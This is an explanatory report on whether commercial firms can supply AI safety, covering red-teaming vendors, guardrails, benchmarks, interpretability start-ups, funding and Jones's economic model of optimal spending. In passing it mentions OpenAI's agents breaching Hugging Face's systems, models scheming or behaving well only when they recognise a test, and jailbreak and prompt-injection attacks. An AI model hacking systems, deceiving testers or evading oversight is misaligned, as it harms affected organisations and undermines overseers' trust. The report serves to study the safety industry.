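# The market for AI safety: can commercial companies supply AI defence on the scale of the risk?

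## What is the AI safety industry, and why ask whether it can grow?

The AI safety industry consists of the companies, charities, public bodies and departments within AI developers that work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, systems such as ChatGPT or Claude that can write, program, look things up and, increasingly, act on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable of these systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

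*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of frontier developers, sorts the harms from AI into four groups. People can deliberately misuse a system for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. A system can do something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as permanently deleting important files. Thieves can steal the AI model or the data that customers have entrusted to it. Ordinary use can also cause harm, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. AI defence is any measure that protects people and institutions from these harms, whether engineers build it into the AI system or place it outside. It is an open question whether businesses can supply enough of it by selling to willing customers, and a good deal of private money now depends on the answer.

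### The basic terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. It works like a driving test, in which the examiner sets every candidate much the same manoeuvres and records how they cope. Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses, as when a shopkeeper pays a locksmith to try the back door. A red team tries whatever might work, whereas an evaluator mostly measures what somebody thought to measure. Neither can prove a system safe. As Brundage and colleagues point out, a system may be capable of worse behaviour than the testers find.

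A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks the unwanted ones, much as a spam filter does for e-mail. AI assurance is the broader term for services that measure and report whether an AI system is trustworthy, including testing, audit and certification. Someone who pays for a survey before buying a house is also buying assurance, since the surveyor reports problems such as damp but doesn't repair them.

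In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so isn't included in its price. If a bar keeps its neighbours awake, their lost sleep is an externality because it isn't included in the price of the drinks. A public good protects or serves everyone, whether or not they paid for it. A flood wall, for example, protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to contribute. Much AI defence has features of both. If a developer stops its model from helping someone design a pathogen, the people who would have fallen ill benefit without paying. Economists generally expect markets to provide too little of this kind of protection.

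### Who supplies AI safety, and who pays

Frontier developers do much of the work themselves. Their own teams train models to refuse dangerous requests, test them before release and watch for misuse afterwards, and the developers pay for this out of sales and investors' money. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessors generally have a fraction of the computing budget, staff and specialised tools available to developers, and most see no more of a model than an ordinary user does. They often have only days to finish an assessment, and rarely more than a few weeks. But the inside teams work for a company that also wants to release the product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early.

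AI safety companies are for-profit firms whose main product is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. Gray Swan, which two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, is a good example. It runs a contest platform on which about 15,000 security specialists try to make well-known models misbehave. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* follows one of them, a 23-year-old engineer at a games company who entered more than 1,000 challenges in just under a year and earned $10,000. Gray Swan uses the specialists' attacks to train two products, an automated attacker and a guardrail. Customers pay for these products, and investors cover much of the cost of growth. When Gray Swan (2026) announced that it had raised $40 million, it claimed more than 20 customers among frontier developers and large businesses. Another firm, Irregular, tests how well models can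 carry out cyberattacks. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before they release their models, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, though Sequoia is an investor in Irregular and therefore not a neutral source.

Security and consulting firms that predate the AI safety industry probe networks for holes, sell protective software and certify that companies handle data properly. Their income comes from the security budgets of ordinary businesses as well as from AI developers. Brundage and colleagues regard this conventional trade, which some leading developers use, as mature, but they find much less outside scrutiny of problems specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Advisory firms also act as intermediaries between new suppliers and their customers. Alspach (2026), in *The 10 Hottest AI Security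 Startups Of 2026 (So Far)*, reports that Presidio, a New York technology-services firm, is working out which AI security start-ups will be useful in the long run and which offer only a narrow feature.

Non-profit evaluators and research groups tend to specialise. SecureBio assesses biological risks, while Transluce mainly studies the inner workings of models. Organisations that assess AI rely on philanthropy and payments from developers in varying proportions. METR, which evaluates frontier models and in August 2026 published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face, is among the stricter about accepting developers' money. It is funded by donors, refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers and, according to its *Featured Research*, takes no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free access to models and free usage of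 them, and could hardly do the work otherwise.

Taxpayers fund the government institutes. The largest that Brundage and colleagues describe is the UK AI Security Institute, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far fewer resources. Both have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of this work, and they want private auditors to do it under public supervision. They give serious reasons, but several of them work for organisations that would supply such audits.

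Brundage and colleagues estimate that, as of December 2025, non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working specifically on the safety of frontier AI. The estimate is rough and covers only the independent part of the field, since it leaves out the developers' own teams and the commercial security industry.

### Safer systems, and protection from other people's systems

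Some of these suppliers' products make an AI system itself safer, while others protect people and institutions from AI, whoever built it and however badly it behaves. Gray Swan's guardrail is of the first kind, since it sits between a model and its users and blocks harmful answers. Xbow, a start-up discussed in Newcomer's *Venture Investors See Big Promise in AI-Native Cybersecurity Startups*, sells the second kind. Its AI agents probe a client's network around the clock so that the client can fix a vulnerability before it is found by attackers, who increasingly use AI themselves.

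Investors' data show a similar division. Help Net Security's *Cyber valuations climb as capital concentrates, AI security expands* (2026) describes a comparison of 98 cybersecurity start-ups that raised their first substantial money in 2025. Among those working on AI, some protected AI models and agents from attack, while others used AI to automate the defence of other systems. The match is imperfect. A product that keeps hackers out of a company's AI agent primarily serves the company, and may do little for bystanders whom the agent could harm without being hacked. Automated network testing is just as useful against human intruders who don't use AI.

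The distinction matters because it determines who has to pay. Only the builder or operator of an AI system can install a guardrail on it, even when the people in danger have no connection to either. A bank or a hospital can buy outward protection for itself without waiting for any developer to act. Outward protection also still has some value when a criminal runs a freely downloadable model on a private machine, beyond the reach of any company's guardrail. But a household cannot escape a pandemic or a region-wide power cut by buying protection.

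The same firm can also sell both kinds of product. Newcomer reports that Anthropic, a frontier developer, has launched a tool that scans software for security holes and suggests repairs. In *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*, Dotan, Weber and colleagues (2026) note the irony that OpenAI and Anthropic could profit from cyber-defence just as the Hugging Face hack has people worrying about rogue AI. Such a developer earns money both from the technology that creates a danger and from protection against it. Rising sales of AI defence are therefore weak evidence that risk is falling, though the protection may still be good and the developer may well know the danger best.

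### Enough money, and money for the right things

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, released the podcast episode *AGI Security* on 22 August 2025. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The guest, Esben Kran, co-director of the research group Apart Research, uses "AGI security" to mean defences that engineers build into the foundations of computers, networks and institutions, rather than a protective layer on top. He thinks, for example, that every data centre running frontier AI will need the highest grade of security.

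Kran did not think individuals could protect themselves against threats on this level today, though he had met founders who hope to use AI to give everyone the kind of security that rich people now get from their staff. The host, Gus Docker, replied that personal protection is of little use if society is falling apart. He said these looked like problems for governments, yet much of the funding was private, and asked whether private funding could scale to the level of security needed.

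Kran answered that the problem with private investment is "mostly about its incentives and not its size". He pointed to Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and said that spending of this order is at least ten times that of the whole Apollo programme. He gave no figure for Apollo, and the ratio is considerably smaller after adjusting 1960s dollars for inflation, but private companies can plainly raise money on a scale that once only governments could. In Kran's view, the investors behind the data centres earn their return from stronger AI and the computing power to run it, not from making either the AI or the data centres secure.

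Kran also says that AI is useless for business or national security unless it is secure, and that only a race between competitors would lead anyone to use insecure AI. If so, customers should demand security and developers should profit from providing it, which is in tension with his earlier claim. The two claims are consistent only if buyers cannot tell a secure system from an insecure one, the race has already begun, or the damage falls on someone other than the buyer. Any of these could be true, and each would call for a different remedy.

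Later in the Future of Life Institute episode, Kran gave an example of private incentives serving the public. Governments once wanted to restrict encryption, he said, but banks needed it to protect financial transactions, and their lobbying helped establish the encryption that now protects ordinary web traffic. This history is simplified, but it shows how the banks' efforts to protect their own money benefited everyone who uses the web.

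So Docker's question needs two tests. The first is size, or whether enough money reaches AI defence compared with what adequate protection would cost. The second is incentives, or whether the money goes where it would prevent the most harm or merely where somebody is willing to pay. An industry can pass one test and fail the other. If spending on AI defence rose tenfold next year, but all of it went on stopping retailers' chatbots from promising discounts that do not exist, the industry would be large but nobody would be safer from an engineered pandemic. The non-profit evaluators have roughly the opposite problem, because they study severe risks that few customers would pay to reduce, but have very few staff.

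The remedies differ as well. More investment or larger grants address a shortage of money, but do not by themselves change what customers want to buy. Weak demand needs a different remedy, perhaps making developers pay for the harm they cause, which would give them a reason to buy protection, or having governments buy the protection that private customers neglect.

Kran has a stake in this industry. He and Finn Metz, who comes from venture capital and private equity, co-founded Seldon Lab, a for-profit accelerator, which gives young companies money, advice and introductions in return for a share of ownership. The announcement for BlueDot Impact's *Inside Seldon Lab*, an online event promoting the accelerator, opened with the prediction that "AGI security will become the second largest industry in history". The prediction included no date or figures. The present scale is more modest. The company,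 also called Seldon Labs, reports on its own funding page that start-ups in its first batch raised over $10 million between them, and that some won contracts with xAI and Anthropic.

An investor in safety companies gains when people believe that large sums are on their way, so the prediction deserves some skepticism. Kran's remark about incentives is less convenient for him, so it is perhaps more credible. His accelerator, Seldon Labs, does try to address the problem. He says it helped start-ups become public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh alongside profit. But Seldon Labs also says that one of the most likely ways its second batch could fail is that some companies "drift away from safety-critical problems" despite its guidance. Investors would then still own several competent firms selling security tools,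 but those firms would do less to reduce the catastrophic risks that the accelerator exists to reduce.

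## What do AI safety companies sell, and to whom?

Whether a firm drifts in this way depends largely on who pays it and for what. AI safety companies sell pre-release tests of models, guardrails and monitoring, benchmark scores, tools for looking inside a model, and the data or simulated workplaces that developers use to train and test their systems. Most of the better-known firms sell more than one of these. Frontier developers buy all of them but are very few in number, whereas any business that uses AI might want a guardrail.

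*Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* covered most of these products in late 2023, before its author, Eric Ho, became chief executive of Goodfire, which sells one of them. Ho thought that frontier developers wanted little from outsiders beyond red teaming, evaluations and labelled data. He called this a small market in which each customer could be worth a lot. The models he had in mind are long out of date, but his reasoning about who would pay still fits the industry fairly well.

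### Tests before release

A developer that commissions an outside test gives the testers access to an unreleased model, and they report what they managed to make it do. A summary usually appears in the system card, the developer's description of a new model and its test results. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research among its outside testers and wrote that the testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for release. Apollo specialises in testing models for deception. According to its *Scheming research*, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model of July 2026, for sabotage, strategic deception and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of the model's own).

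OpenAI values such work partly as protection against "self-confirmation", the tendency of a team to find what it expects to find. The developer also gets something to show governments and customers. Fees are seldom public, but the amount of labour sometimes is. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for longer assessments inside the company. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's part takes six people four months. Those two person-years of skilled work produce two reports on OpenAI.

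A firm can sell more tests for dangerous capabilities only by hiring more people, and Ho expected the tests to remain manual for some time. He thought compliance auditing was the better business, because software can do much of the work of checking whether a company follows a list of required practices.

Commercial testers also compete with organisations that don't charge, such as METR and AVERI, the non-profit institute that Brundage runs. AVERI audited Google DeepMind without compensation. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits for using the models of six companies, including Google DeepMind. A start-up will struggle to charge a high price for a test if a respected non-profit might do something similar for free. However, non-profits may not be able to provide free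 audits at scale, and Brundage has raised the idea of pooled industry funding to pay for them.

### How Gray Swan moved from research to protection

Gray Swan's founders, the Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, spent over a decade studying how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. Frontier developers then began using the company's tests. Gray Swan says it is cited in 11 recent system cards, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

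The products for ordinary businesses grew out of the same attacks. Arena, the contest platform, has produced more than a million records of attacks, by Gray Swan's count. Shade, the automated attacker, tries similar attacks on a customer's AI system before launch and again as the customer changes the software. Cygnal, the guardrail, enforces rules the customer has written. Because both products learn from the contest, a trick that a contestant invents to win a prize can earn the company money in a developer's test, in Shade and in Cygnal. Once Gray Swan has trained the software, serving another subscriber should cost far less than staffing another test.

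Gray Swan's work for frontier developers also helps it sell the rest of what it offers. Jake Flomenberg, a partner at Wing Venture Capital, argues that corporate security teams now hold their own AI systems to the standard that frontier developers demand. He has an interest in saying so, because Wing led Gray Swan's $40 million funding round in May 2026 with another fund, Madrona. Snowflake, a data-storage company, also admires Gray Swan and has invested in it. Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its own platform, which lets Gray Swan reach Snowflake's business customers without finding each one itself.

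It is hard to tell how far the move has gone. In May, Gray Swan claimed "over 20 customers", but it counted frontier developers and enterprises together and gave no revenue figure. It also claimed that no other AI security company had as much access to the leading developers or as much trust from them. Three months later, its competitor Alice claimed to work with eight of the ten leading developers, which casts some doubt on Gray Swan's claim.

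### Guardrail and monitoring subscriptions

A business that offers its customers a chatbot usually rents the underlying model from somebody else. The business can't do much about how the developer trained the model, but it can add a guardrail that applies its own rules and keeps a record for staff to review. An insurer, for instance, might forbid its chatbot to promise that a claim will succeed. Suppliers generally sell guardrails by subscription, often at a price that depends on use.

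WitnessAI, founded in 2023, sells software that lets enterprises monitor AI agents and control how their staff use AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *WitnessAI Raises $58M*, the company claims that its annual recurring revenue (current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate) grew by more than 500% in twelve months. It gives no starting figure, and such growth is much easier from a small base.

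Alice is one of the few firms that have hinted at their revenue. It began in 2018 as ActiveFence and spent most of its early years tracking fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation for consumer platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026). Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, says in Calcalist's *Alice raises $140 million at $700-800 million valuation* that the company started working with AI developers such as Cohere in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The earlier work produced Rabbit Hole, a large database of real attacks and harmful material from which Alice now draws test cases for AI.

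Alice sells different things to AI developers and enterprises. Its researchers attack models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before the models are released. They try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Enterprises mostly get software, which they use to write their own policies, simulate attacks on their own systems and monitor live traffic.

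In August 2026 Alice (2026) announced $140 million from investors led by Apax Digital and said it was approaching $100 million in annual recurring revenue. The revenue figure covers the whole company, including its older business of protecting online platforms, which may still bring in a large part. Alice says its AI business has grown more than 500% over two years but does not give that business's share of revenue. With about 400 employees, Alice is in any case much bigger than most AI safety companies.

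Reports differ on Alice's valuation, the price that investors put on the whole company. According to *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026), Schwartz told Bloomberg that it was close to $1 billion. Calcalist reported $700 million to $800 million, and Globes (2026), relying on unnamed sources, reported $800 million. Dina also notes that SentinelOne, a listed security company and one of the new investors, now owns part of a firm that sells to the same buyers as it does.

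Competition is probably the main limit on growth. Ho warned that new monitoring firms would face established suppliers such as Datadog, which already sell software-monitoring tools and have the customers. The model developers are rivals too. Alice describes its enterprise product as closing the gap between a model's built-in safeguards and each organisation's own requirements. Better built-in safeguards would narrow that gap, though no developer is likely to learn every insurer's rules.

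### Paid benchmarking

Vals AI, founded in 2024, charges developers to run their models on its benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares the developers to students who pay to sit the SAT, the American university entrance test, Inc. Russia reports. The developers learn where their models are weak, and businesses use the results to choose which model to buy. Vals also has a testing programme for US federal agencies. A newer product lets anyone turn a collection of code into a custom coding test, with some free credits to start.

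Vals keeps its tasks secret and limits the number of runs, since developers can train a model on any test whose answers they have seen. According to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Investing in Vals*, the company can deliver results within hours of getting access to a model. Apollo's assessment, by contrast, took four months. But Vals's tests become less useful over time. In May 2026 it replaced a finance benchmark on which the leading models had become hard to tell apart. Rebuilding tests costs money, but it also gives customers a reason to come back. Li and colleagues naturally stress the repeat business, since they work for Andreessen Horowitz, the venture firm that led the latest investment in Vals.

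Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, announced that investment in August. Vals raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. He claims that revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but gives no dollar figure. He also claims that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all cited Vals's results. Vals had 25 employees at the time, up from eight earlier in the year. If the investors had valued it at eight times its revenue, it would have been bringing in $50 million a year, or $2 million per employee. It seems more likely that they were paying for growth they expect later.

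Much of Vals's testing measures whether a model does useful work in law, finance or programming. Vals also tests for cybersecurity, biosecurity, mental health and respect for the Geneva Conventions, but a developer that pays for a legal benchmark is mostly trying to build a better legal assistant. Krishnan describes AI progress as repeated "hill-climbing", in which researchers define a measurable objective and improve a model until it does well, and he presents Vals as a supplier of new objectives. Vals sells AI assurance, but whether it counts as an AI safety company depends on how much of its income comes from the tests for dangerous behaviour. It hasn't disclosed that share.

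### Tools for looking inside a model

Interpretability tools inspect how a model works internally, while ordinary tests examine only its answers. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, only inspecting its internal workings has much chance of revealing the problem. Goodfire is the best-funded start-up in this field for which figures are available. It raised $50 million in 2025 to develop its platform, Ember (Goodfire, *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*), and announced a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion (Goodfire, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*).

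Ai2, a non-profit that publishes the data and methods behind its models, describes how Goodfire used its tools to trace unwanted behaviour back through preference training, in which examples of better and worse answers shape a model (Ai2, 2026). A developer who knows which examples caused the behaviour can remove them. Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, a customer with money and a real problem outside AI safety. Together they study models that read DNA, partly in the hope of finding new signs of disease.

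Goodfire supplies OpenAI with researchers as well as software. Under the November agreement, its researchers work inside OpenAI and analyse models during training. Their "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, although Goodfire will also publish findings. TheZvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems a fair description. Such work is legitimate, but buyers should not confuse it with an independent audit.

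Before agreeing a contract with Goodfire, OpenAI explored buying the company for more than $5 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* links the talks to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. ITHome's Chinese summary of the story, *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, reports that Goodfire's managers preferred to stay independent and sell to several developers, which they thought might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic, one of those developers, already owned a small stake after investing $1 million in 2025.

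Goodfire's tools need to read a model's internal state, which businesses that rent a model over the internet can't see. Goodfire can therefore sell only to companies that build models or run freely downloadable ones, and there are far fewer of these than companies that use AI.

### Data and practice environments

Developers also buy training material, such as simulated offices where AI agents learn office work by attempting tasks, and human-written examples that teach models what to refuse. Ho proposed one business that would build environments a customer could set up, run an agent in and automatically clear away. Another would recruit specialists, for example in biology or nuclear physics, to write examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. It could charge for the finished data or for introducing developers to experts.

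Ho saw obstacles to both. Companies use agents in such different settings that one supplier might not be able to simulate enough of them, and AI-generated data might replace much of what people write. The more awkward problem for safety is that buyers can also use the product to improve capabilities. A simulated company network in which a developer watches for misbehaviour is also a good place to train a more capable agent. Ho admitted that it is hard to advance safety without advancing capabilities, and argued only that doing both is better than advancing capabilities alone.

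### What venture capital demands

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, most of which never repay the money. If a fund puts equal sums into ten start-ups and nine return nothing, a tenfold gain on the tenth only gets the fund's money back. Investors therefore look for start-ups that could become very large. They have little interest in a modest firm that does useful work at a small profit.

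As an illustration with assumed figures, if investors pay $40 million for 20% of a company, they value it at $200 million. For them to get a tenfold return, the company must become worth $2 billion. If buyers will then pay eight times annual recurring revenue, it needs $250 million in such revenue. But an early investor's share usually shrinks as the company issues new shares to later investors, which is called dilution. If the 20% shrinks to 12%, the same return requires the company to be worth about $3.3 billion, with over $400 million in annual recurring revenue.

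The multiple of eight is reasonable, since Alice's reported valuations are seven to ten times the revenue it claims. The 20% stake may be too high. Vals gave up only about 10% for its $40 million, assuming that the $400 million valuation includes the new money. The smaller stake is good for the founders, but it doubles the revenue they need to give the new investors the same return. The last column below applies the tenfold return and the multiple of eight to each firm's latest valuation, again ignoring dilution.

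| Firm | Latest round | Valuation | Yearly recurring revenue for a tenfold return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | $40 million, May 2026 | not announced | unknown |
| Vals AI | $40 million, August 2026 | $400 million | $500 million |
| Alice | $140 million, August 2026 | $700 million to $1 billion (disputed) | $875 million to $1.25 billion |
| Goodfire | $150 million, February 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $1.6 billion |

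Investors in a firm as established as Alice usually accept less than a tenfold return, because they are less likely to lose everything. But a firm that nearly reaches $100 million a year after eight years, with an older business to support it, is still less than halfway to the $250 million in the illustration.

Testing before release is very unlikely to bring a company $250 million a year. If a person-year of expert testing sells for $500,000, an assessment on the scale of Apollo's would cost $1 million, and a firm that sold four a year to each of ten developers would take in $40 million. To reach $250 million, it would need $25 million a year from each developer. Guardrails have a better chance, since a thousand businesses paying $250,000 a year each would be enough, or five thousand paying $50,000. Benchmarking might reach the target if enterprises pay for it as well as developers. Data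 and environments might too, if demand from developers keeps growing, though much of the growth could come from customers who want more capable agents.

Goodfire's investors could instead have made their money by selling the company. The offer of over $5 billion was more than four times the February valuation, and it required only one customer to want the technology badly. A start-up can therefore give its investors a decent return by being useful to a single frontier developer, if it is willing to be acquired.

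A firm that wants to stay independent has a financial reason to sell to enterprises. In a reply to Ho's post, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn imagined an organisation that sets out to evaluate the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. It soon finds that only a few developers build such models, while many companies with less advanced systems would pay well for tests of their own applications. The organisation's work can change without anyone acting in bad faith, because each step towards the paying customers seems a sensible way to keep it going, and eventually some investors and employees are there only for the product. Ho agreed that the business model mattered a great deal and thought that a firm's culture and choice of investors could help it resist this pressure.

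Hobbhahn's organisation has to choose between two kinds of work, but Gray Swan and Alice do both. Their attacks on frontier models supply material for their enterprise products, and the names of the models' developers help to sell those products. This gives them a commercial reason to keep testing the most advanced models, but its strength depends on how many extra subscriptions the testing brings in. A corporate customer worried about leaked data has little use for a test of whether a model would help to build a biological weapon.

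## How large is the industry, and how large is the need?

The AI safety industry looks several times larger if this kind of corporate work is included. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned a count that includes it. DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) reports that 524 firms were selling AI assurance in the UK, employing an estimated 12,572 people.

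### Counting the firms

The 524 firms produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it spends on goods and services from other firms. An auditor that sells £100,000 of reports and pays £30,000 for software and outside help adds £70,000. The firms' revenue must therefore have been higher than £1.01 billion.

Only 84 of the firms specialise in AI assurance. Most of these are small, and together they contribute £360 million, about a third of the total. The others are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms that sell assurance alongside other services, and 33 companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house. Specialists and AI developers employ 96% of the workforce, which leaves about 500 people at the other 215 firms, or just over two each on average. Including consultancies with small AI practices therefore adds many firms but few workers. Including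 the AI developers increases the industry's measured size much more, and they presumably account for most of the value added by non-specialists.

Much of the business that DSIT counts has little to do with engineered pandemics or AI agents that escape control. The count includes training courses, advice on company procedures and compliance audits as well as technical tests of AI systems. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and most buyers want to protect their reputations. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming. DSIT leaves out non-profits and universities, which do some of the most relevant work, because they don't sell commercial services.

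Any commercial forecast for "the AI safety market" depends on the same choice of boundary, which changes the total almost threefold in DSIT's data alone. Estimates of future demand vary even more. DSIT thinks buyers might spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more than they do now, a nearly fivefold range.

DSIT forecasts that the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035. In his foreword, the minister says this depends on government action, but the underlying analysis extends the growth rate of the previous five years and assumes that many of today's barriers remain. If the forecast also measures value added, it implies growth of about 18% a year for eleven years, which is fast but not absurd for a new industry. An earlier government study found only 17 specialised firms, although some of the increase to 84 may reflect a more thorough search.

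DSIT also concludes that AI assurance is bigger in Britain, relative to the economy, than in the United States, Germany or France. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so AI assurance probably added less than £8 billion, or about $10 billion, to the American economy in 2024. This is a crude ceiling based on a broad definition. The market has certainly grown since then, but the latest funding rounds of Gray Swan, Vals, Alice and Goodfire total only $370 million, which the companies will spend over several years.

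### Donors and governments

Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, are among the largest donors to AI safety. They give mostly through the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that they gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025. Over the years the largest share of their money has gone to global health, so they probably spent well under $600 million on AI safety that year. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that one grant of $36 million supports Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

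The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, gave away only $7.6 million in 2024 but has promised at least $1 billion for 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists health research, jobs, community programmes and what the foundation calls AI resilience among the purposes. AI resilience includes safer models, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The foundation hasn't announced how much each purpose will receive. It has also pledged $25 billion for similar causes, but without a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

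Much larger sums may be coming. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan describes this figure as a model's projection that covers all causes and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has filed to do so. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.

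The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic could seek a valuation of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 5% of the shares would be worth $100 billion. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would provide $1 billion a year, more than Tuna and Moskovitz now give to all causes. But Stan observes that such funding rises and falls with the value of AI companies. A crash in their shares would shrink the budgets of the people who check them, even if the technology were no safer.

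Government budgets are small by comparison. Even the UK AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is only about $90 million.

### What developers spend on their own safety work

Frontier developers probably spend more on safety than donors and governments do, but they mostly don't disclose how much. Anthropic's draft prospectus, the document a company prepares for investors before selling shares to the public, gave no figure for safety research, according to the Indian Express. It described the returns on this work as unclear.

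About 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on the pace of progress.

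Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. Applying the 6% to that sum gives about $356 million, or roughly $700 million over a full year. This estimate leaves out salaries, counts all internal use as research and assumes that one week in July was typical. Even if the true figure is half that, Anthropic alone spends several times the UK institute's budget on computing power for safety. The $356 million is only about 2% of Anthropic's revenue for the half-year.

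### Jones's model of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to calculate what a sensible society would spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output, mostly by limiting economic activity, in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but he thinks a similar effort deserves consideration for AI because many AI experts put the danger at least as high.

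The second ingredient is the value of a life, which American government agencies put at about $10 million when they decide, for example, whether a safer road is worth building. The figure summarises what people pay for small reductions in danger, not what anyone would accept to die. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, together they pay $10 million and on average save one life. By the same reasoning, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual output of about $85,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that comes to 5% or 6% of output a year, close to Jones's headline figure of 5%.

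That calculation assumes that the money removes the entire risk. Jones's formal model allows for money that works less well. A typical person has income $y$ and spends $x$ of it on reducing the risk, which leaves $y-x$ to consume. The person chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x)+\bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\beta V .$$

Here $u$ is the satisfaction from consumption now, $\delta(x)$ is the probability of extinction after spending $x$ on safety, $V$ is the value of life after that if people survive, and $\beta$ reduces that value somewhat because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety means consuming less today in return for a better chance of survival. The best amount to spend is where another dollar of safety is worth as much as another dollar of consumption.

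If $s$ is the share of income spent on safety, the condition for the best amount becomes

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\eta\times\delta\times\tilde V .$$

Effectiveness, $\eta$, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of future life, $\tilde V$, is $10 million divided by the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year, or about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1% and a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. This is Jones's quick argument for spending nearly 2% of output.

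For the full results he needs to know how risk responds to larger sums, and he assumes the curve

$$\delta(x)=(1-\varphi)\,\delta_0+\varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x}.$$

The starting risk $\delta_0$ is 1%. Spending can remove at most a fraction $\varphi$ of it, which Jones sets at half. The constant $\alpha$ determines how quickly spending reduces the removable half. He chooses it so that spending a full year's output on safety would remove half of the removable risk. The danger comes once, after ten years. Jones gives no weight to future generations, so the result doesn't depend on how much they matter.

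Under these baseline assumptions, optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of output a year for ten years. The table shows how this figure changes when Jones alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Recommended spending, % of output a year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
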